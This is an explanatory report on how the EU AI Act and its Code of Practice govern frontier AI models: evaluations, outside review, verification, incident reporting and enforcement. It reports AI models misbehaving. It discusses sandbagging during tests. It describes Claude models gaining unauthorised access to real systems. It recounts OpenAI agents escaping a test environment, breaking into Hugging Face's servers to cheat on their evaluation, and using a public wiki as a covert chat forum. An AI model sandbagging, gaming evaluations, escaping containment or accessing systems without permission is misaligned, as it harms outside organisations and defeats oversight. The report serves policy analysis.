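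Companies also have a financial reason to find that a model is below the next tier, which Anthropic gave as one justification for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Judging whether a model has reached a threshold can also be difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out involved assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

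Companies have to justify their choices against the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. If independent researchers developed a much better test of cyber abilities, a company could not keep using an old one merely because its competitors still used it.

The Code constrains how companies measure risk more than how much risk they accept. It requires at least state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risks. Risk tiers, safety margins and safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which the Code defines in a way that lets a company rely on best practice, and best practice depends on what providers accept. A company's Framework as a whole must be state of the art, so the AI Office could still object to unusually lenient tiers. But it would need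 a technical argument for a stricter limit, and there is often no scientific basis for one.

The AI Office also reviews the evidence, but companies do not need its approval to release a model. The office may have months to study a company's first Framework. The Model Report, which contains the results for the actual model, can arrive on the day of release, or the company can submit an interim version that day and the full version three weeks later. The office can then ask for more evidence or use its enforcement powers, but people may already be using the model by then.

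The way the Code is interpreted can still limit companies' discretion. At the taskforce meeting in July 2026, signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its approach to safety when competitors release potentially unsafe models. A company might argue that its model adds little danger because criminals can already use a rival's. The AI Office insisted that such clauses require exceptional circumstances and appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Anthropic's policy allows decisions based partly on marginal risk if its board and a separate oversight trust approve the report. This approval is a safeguard, but it does not settle whether the circumstances are exceptional.

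Following the Code also does not conclusively prove compliance. If Company A had set its tier 2 limit at 50 per cent and released the model without filters, the AI Office could still have concluded that the company had failed to mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires.

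## Testing models and checking what developers say

Company A placed its model in tier 2 because of two test scores, 24 per cent on ordinary business software and 4 per cent on well-defended networks. The AI Office receives such scores from the provider and cannot interpret them without knowing how the provider obtained them. A low score can mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers chose the wrong tasks, gave the model too little time or overlooked a software bug.

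### From a threat to a test score

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where the AI model would help. Company A's threat model describes the criminal group that attacks water utilities through their remote maintenance software, so the company tests whether its model can find and exploit flaws in such software. The main danger is that the threat model leaves something out. If the group could get in more easily by tricking an employee into revealing a password, a test of software flaws would miss the way the model could help the group most. For this reason the Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks.

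The evaluators then turn the threat model into tasks with a clear result. A task is useless if the model saw the solution in its training data, and with a small set of tasks, chance can strongly affect the score. If Company A's model solved 12 of 50 tasks, its score would be 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 14 to 37 per cent. Company A's safety margin of 10 points would not cover even this statistical error. With 120 successes in 500 tasks, the interval would be 20 to 28 per cent. Both calculations assume that the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, which is rarely true.

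The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Evaluators give the model suitable tools, more computing time and software that lets it plan and retry, and they use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works needs only one success, so a single-attempt score understates the danger.

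Elicitation is harder if a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company thinks. Evaluators can search a model's chain of thought for signs of sandbagging, or train the model briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps. Neither check is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete and brief training can fail to bring out a hidden ability.

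Comparing a result with a risk tier looks simple when the tier is a percentage, but is much harder for an ability such as automating AI research, which has no obvious pass mark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated this threshold, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous risk report. Anyone comparing the two reports therefore has to check first whether a changed result comes from the model or from the threshold.

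### From the score to the real world

The final step is to infer what a model could do outside the test. Simulated networks often have no security staff to notice an intruder, so a success there can overstate the danger. A failure can understate it, because an experienced criminal could help the model past the step where it got stuck. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how many people would try an attack or how well their targets would defend themselves.

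Experience after release can fill some of these gaps. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR relied partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents when assessing Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developer. Such a record is good evidence against frequent problems, but rare ones could easily fail to appear in so short a time. If the chance of a disaster were the same every week, eight weeks without one would rule out only a weekly chance above about 31 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

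More realistic tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's public models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

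Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. These cases are hard to interpret because a model that breaks into a real server under such instructions may be ignoring limits or treating the server as part of the exercise. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions in which attackers work.

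### Best and consistent performance

A regulator needs to know a model's best performance when it assesses what an attacker could achieve. When it assesses safeguards, it needs to know their worst performance, because they have failed if the model answers a dangerous request even once after refusing it nine times.

Two models with the same average refusal rate can differ in how consistently they refuse. Suppose testers send two models the same 1,000 harmful requests once each, and both refuse 95 per cent. The first model always answers the same 50 requests and refuses the rest, while the second has a 5 per cent chance of answering any request each time it receives one.

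The testers could tell the two models apart by sending each request 20 times in different wordings and counting how many requests each model refused every time. The first model would refuse 950 of the 1,000 every time. The second would refuse only about 360 every time, if the tries are independent. The first model's developer could look for a common cause in the 50 failures, whereas the second model's weakness affects every request.

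### The Code's standards for evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets the standards for evaluations in the full risk assessment before release. The quicker tests that a company runs during development do not have to meet them. The appendix requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

| Requirement | Meaning | Ways to demonstrate it |
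|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting | Enough tasks, repeated runs under different conditions, no test questions in the training data, close reading of what the model did |
| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test environment differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Successful repetition by outsiders, or secure release of test data and code to the AI Office |

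Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities with at least the skill of the attackers in their own threat model, and give the model at least the tools it will have in expected use. If Company A assumes that criminals would connect its model to common hacking software, its testers must do the same. The more a signatory's case for release depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them under attack.

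The evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used evaluation method would indicate this. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The teams also need enough computing power, staff and engineering help, for example to find bugs that artificially lower a score. The Code considers it appropriate to give them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

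These requirements are easier to apply to some risks than to others. In a cyber test, an exploit either works or doesn't, and other testers can repeat the attempt. Loss of control depends partly on a tendency that a model might show only when nobody is testing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A company can therefore follow Appendix 3 carefully and still know little about the risk of loss of control.

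### Outside evaluators and the exemptions

The second draft of the Code required outside testing before a model's release in only two cases. The final text requires it for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own team, and the company must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources.

"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and that the company does not control the evaluator's conclusions. A fee for one evaluation would probably be acceptable, but an organisation that earned most of its income from a single developer would find it hard to qualify. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, if they see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The company may not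 store or analyse their test inputs and the model's answers without permission. Without this rule, it could learn the questions and train the model to pass.

In its Model Report, the company must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose these evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources they had, unless the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office.

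The first exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Such a call and 20 business days of testing would together take eight weeks, so a company that releases models every few months has to plan the search well before training ends.

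The second exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must show for the risk in question that:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk
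- it knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and has no other reason, to expect a material increase in risk.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests it was not safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

The exception spares companies from repeating expensive tests on a slightly cheaper or faster version of an old model. But it relies on quick benchmarks to decide whether a thorough evaluation is necessary, and these are more likely to miss an unusual new ability. Small gains could also add up. If a company compared its second model with its first and its third with its second, each step might be minor even though the third model was clearly more capable than the first. The Code does not expressly forbid such a chain of comparisons, but the company would have to include a safety margin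 in each one and could not ignore a material increase in risk that it knew about.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public examples of outside scrutiny come from voluntary agreements. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to 15 July, including one it had no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

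To make its case, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew of would probably do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. It also argued that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

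METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

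The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and a company that has relied on it will then need much better evidence about its safeguards. The withheld examples also matter for the Code, under which the AI Office receives the full Model Report and the public receives at most a summary. Someone who reads only the summary could reasonably reach a more favourable view than the office.

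A review like this would not meet the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, because METR examined a document and did not test the models. METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR's November review of automated AI research drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings.

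Criticism from outside can also improve a company's evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These reviews depend on companies' consent, and a company that dislikes the findings can decline the next one.

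### The AI Office's capacity to test

The AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it without that consent, but it needs people who can run the tests. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow the frontier of AI development. They wanted the Commission to learn from the UK institute, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying far more than usual government salaries and hiring quickly.

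The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and his tasks include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk reports that the office briefed the Advisory Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research on 16 November 2026. The office therefore now does at least some of the monitoring that the chairs had found missing.

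The AI Office can use contractors for specialised tests. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including work on the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and those that can may also work for developers, so the office has to watch for conflicts of interest.

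National institutes are another source of expertise. Under the Code, signatories should consider information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when identifying risks, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. The UK institute already tests leading models, and Germany's DE-AISI plans to do so too. The AI Office can use what such institutes publish, but it would need agreements with them, and perhaps with the developers, to see confidential results. There is no public sign that the office had completed its own evaluation of a leading model by early December 2026.

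### Verifying a provider's claims

Besides checking how much compute a company used, a regulator might want to confirm that a reported score came from the model on the market, or that a safeguard runs on every request.

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that, for the next eleven months, the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, about 133 million in all. Someone testing the public product would have seen working filters and missed the gap. Finding it required internal records, and in this case Anthropic disclosed the problem itself.

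Preparing for an outside check can also expose mistakes. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test records for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth after assembling records for METR, when it noticed a set that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no further cases of similar severity. A regulator could not read that many records by hand, so it would have to use its own AI tools or trust the developer's model to search for misbehaviour by closely related models.

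Some methods of verification are available today, while others are still research proposals:

| Claim | Usable now, with access | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Comparing the provider's estimate with cloud bills, chip inventories and electricity use | Chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their work; repeating random parts of the training |
| Test results | Repeating the test and reading randomly chosen samples | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer |
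| Safeguards | Attack tests by outsiders and inspection of internal logs | Proof from the hardware that a filter ran on every request |

Suppose Company B declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. With the Commission's example chip, running at half its peak speed, that takes about 5 million chip-hours. If the company's cloud bills show 20 million, it has to explain the other 15 million. It may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, which don't count towards the threshold. But if the company also rented chips elsewhere and did not mention them, the bills it disclosed could match its declaration even though the declaration is incomplete.

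Repeating part of the training would give stronger evidence. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between saves. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and check that the result matched the next saved copy. For the model with 400 billion parameters, repeating 1 per cent of the training would take about 200,000 chip-hours. The inspector would need access to the developer's most valuable secrets and a way to allow for small numerical differences between chips. This method would also miss any training that the developer had left out of the records.

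Cryptography could reduce the need to share secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes the method hard to use for the largest models. Hardware is a more practical starting point, because some chips can already certify which software they are running. The Code lists this technique as a protection against theft. With further work, it might also let outside evaluators confirm that they are testing the version customers use.

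Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the November 2026 letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked for the capacity to verify evaluation results as well as compute claims. According to Uuk, they did so because the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations.

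The EU could start checking evaluation results without new research. The AI Office can request extra test samples and have an outside team repeat the most important tests. Cotra worries, however, that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. The Code partly requires such claims, since a Model Report must include the conditions under which its argument for release would fail. The AI Office could check whether Company A's model scored 4 per cent on the network tests, but it would still need a better science of risk to say how safe a model with that score is.

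## How the AI Office learns of problems and enforces the rules

A Model Report contains what a provider knew about a model at release. If the model later causes harm, the AI Office has to learn of it from the provider or someone else. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to compel answers, test models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

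### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

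The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

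Industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague. For example, the Act does not specify how much property damage counts as serious harm.

Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they depend on the type of harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Initial report due within |
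|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company has more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread to new victims within days.

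Suppose Company A learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into dozens of water utilities. The utilities restore supplies within a day, so the disruption probably doesn't count as irreversible, and the five-day deadline for cyberattacks applies. By 6 March, Company A must report what it knows about the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. It can also recommend steps to the AI Office, such as warning other utilities.

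While the incident remains unresolved, Company A sends an update at least every four weeks, so the first is due by 3 April. If it has repaired what it can and dealt with the related systemic risks by 20 April, it has until 19 June to send a final report. The report must explain the root cause, including what the criminals asked for, how they got round the safeguards and what the model produced.

The company must keep its records of the incident for at least five years. The Code's recitals also call on companies to collect such information before anything goes wrong. The relevant logs are often scattered across a company and may be overwritten before the company notices the incident.

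The deadlines run from the day a company learns of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that never looked for incidents could report very late without missing a deadline. To prevent this, Commitment 9 requires signatories to follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users, and companies that build on their models, to report incidents.

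The rule on reporting cyberattacks has a gap. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them, and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence. A company could argue that a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it also causes one of the listed harms. On that reading, the company might not have to report an intruder who looked around its servers but damaged nothing. The argument is weaker if the intruder copied personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

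Signatories must also pay attention to near misses. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code makes them a possible reason to reassess a Framework or update a Model Report. The AI Office does not automatically receive a list of near misses, but it learns of them if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident or if it asks.

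Companies may hesitate to report an ambiguous event because reporting it can look like admitting fault. The Code therefore states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission's published reporting template says the same, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

Providers may miss problems or keep quiet about them, so the AI Office has also opened channels for other people. The European Commission described them when enforcement began:

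| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches by the model's provider |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |

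The start-up that builds a CV-sorting program on another company's model could use the downstream channel if the model's developer withheld documentation the Act requires. A job applicant who thinks the program broke the rules would have to complain to a national authority, because the AI Office does not supervise the start-up. If the model's own developer sold the program, the applicant could use the office's complaint tool.

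An employee can know that the company ignored a bad test result, or that a filter does not run on some conversations, while customers and applicants see only the finished product. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that existing law did not protect such employees well enough. They asked for a dedicated channel with anonymous communication, deadlines for a response, and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets and going public.

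The whistleblower tool is the dedicated channel for reports, and the Commission promises that it is secure and confidential. The Commission's announcement of the tool does not mention response deadlines or the rules for going public. Even if a report is kept confidential, an employer may be able to guess who made it if, for example, only five people knew about a failed test.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to explain its reasons, but the Commission decides whether to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider that the panel needs for its work. Without such requests, independent experts have to rely mostly on what companies publish.

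### From information requests to fines

Once the AI Office suspects a problem, it has four main powers. Joel Christoph's analysis for Lawfare describes them as a graduated sequence:

| Article | Power | Typical reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Checking whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | The documents are insufficient, or the panel has sent an alert |
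| 93 | Require compliance or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The office has found a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 91, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. If the reply is not enough, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the Scientific Panel. For Company A, it might have outside testers repeat the attacks on the model's filters and compare the success rate with the 4 in 1,000 the company reported.

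The Commission can skip some of these steps. It can fine a provider without testing the model if the provider's own documents show a breach. But under Article 93, it can order safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so using this power depends on the AI Office's ability to evaluate models.

Withdrawal is the most drastic measure, and its effect depends on how the provider released the model. If people use the model through the provider's servers, the provider can cut off access at once. If the provider published the parameters, it can stop offering the download but cannot retrieve copies people already have.

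Models released before August 2025 are still in their transitional period. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document their reasoning.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and 3 per cent of that is $10.5 billion, or about €9.7 billion at that year's average exchange rate. This fits Lawfare's estimate of more than €9 billion. A fine imposed in 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025, which was higher.

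The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could still face a fine of €15 million, which is 15 per cent of its turnover. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. It must hear the provider first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

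Article 101 also applies the 3 per cent limit to providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a breach. Lawfare gives a lower maximum for such refusals of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, which matches the penalty in Article 99 for misleading national authorities.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

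The AI Office can start a structured dialogue with a provider before it uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93. The provider explains its internal tests and safeguards, and the office can then narrow its request or decide that it needs no further action. This dialogue is a formal step in the Act, unlike the technical compliance dialogues that the office routinely holds with providers.

If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Suppose the outside testers get past Company A's filters in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The company offers to restrict access to the model's cyber abilities to vetted security professionals until it has improved the filters, and to let an independent evaluator test the filters every three months. The Commission could accept this offer within weeks, whereas a dispute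 over whether the company broke the law by relying on the old filters could take years.

Lawfare notes that EU competition law has a similar procedure. The drawback is that the Commission does not have to decide whether the company broke the law, so Company A's filters improve, but other providers still don't know how weak a filter can be before it breaches Article 55.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

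The most important case so far began shortly before the AI Office gained these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported. Two OpenAI models had left their test environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets.

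*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models, including OpenAI's flagship model Sol, had exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

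The public learned of the intrusion from a blog post by OpenAI. OpenAI also reported it to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The public record does not show whether the report came before the blog post or within the Code's five-day deadline. The office can still be criticised for apparently relying on OpenAI's report, since there is no public sign that it had detected the intrusion by itself.

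Two other incidents give more reason for concern. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

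The other incident involved a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as an improvised chat forum. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it and that the Commission had confirmed this, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts appear to be based on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Euractiv's account is more likely to be right, because it is later and its reporter had been in direct contact with the Commission about OpenAI's reports.

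Neither incident clearly meets the Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only the worst cases. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal procedure for reporting incidents faster.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The harm an escaped agent causes depends partly on luck. If the agent finds a well-defended server, there may be nothing to report, even though the developer's containment failed in the same way. For a regulator concerned with loss of control, the escape is a more useful warning than the harm that results from it.

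### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The AI Act may not cover the intrusion at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test, so the company could argue that the Act did not apply.

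That argument has several possible answers. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI had not intended to test its models on anyone's live systems. It also covers only work before release, so OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exclusion for Sol if that model was already on the EU market at the time. The Code's signatories also recognise that they should assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release.

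The Commission seems to be considering such an approach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge how OpenAI managed its models' risks, and the intrusion would be evidence of a failure. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

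If the exclusion covers such cases, the AI Office has no authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. Developers test new models before finishing the safeguards, and often remove the safeguards to measure what a model can do. If the exclusion does not cover such cases, companies will need to know which internal tests fall under the Act. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it will do so only if someone brings a case.

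### What the AI Office has done so far

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assessed and mitigated systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the office would continue them after August 2026, using its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

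The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, who represents providers in dealings with the office, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. This broad first round fits a July report that the office would probably start with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*).

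In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during the misconfigured tests that the company had disclosed. The AI Office made the requests because it thought the two companies had voluntarily provided insufficient documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting. Executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

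By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more. Uuk summarises a report by Rapporteur, a news outlet, on the questions, which covered:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

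The last of these matters even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If developers can no longer follow what a model is doing, some of the safeguards in their Model Reports may not work as described.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The office had therefore used its power under Article 91 several times, but there was no public sign that it had evaluated a model under Article 92 or ordered measures under Article 93.

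### Staff and expertise

The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare. These figures may count slightly different groups, but the unit was far below both targets. To grow from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030, it would need a net gain of about 28 people a year.

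If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk models, as the chairs assumed, a staff of 36 means two to seven people per provider. They have to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, answer providers' questions and prepare legal decisions. Evaluations add to this work. Testing one model would occupy a third of the unit if it took three people for each of the Code's four compulsory risks. The office can hire outside evaluators, but according to Lawfare, there are even fewer qualified evaluators than office staff. The AI Omnibus has also given the office more AI systems to supervise.

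A few lawyers can send the same information request to twenty companies. Judging the answers takes more staff, who must be able to tell whether a test was thorough, and the companies employ many more such people than the AI Office does. This may be one reason why the office had used only its easiest formal power by December.

### Lessons from the Digital Services Act

The Commission was in a similar position with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. It issued the first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

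| | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | August 2023 for the largest platforms | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023 | None by early December 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces | The Commission, for the largest platforms' main duties | The Commission |

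If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X. Lawfare argues that even without fines, the Commission's early information requests and preliminary findings under the DSA changed the approach of platforms that might otherwise have treated the law as a formality.

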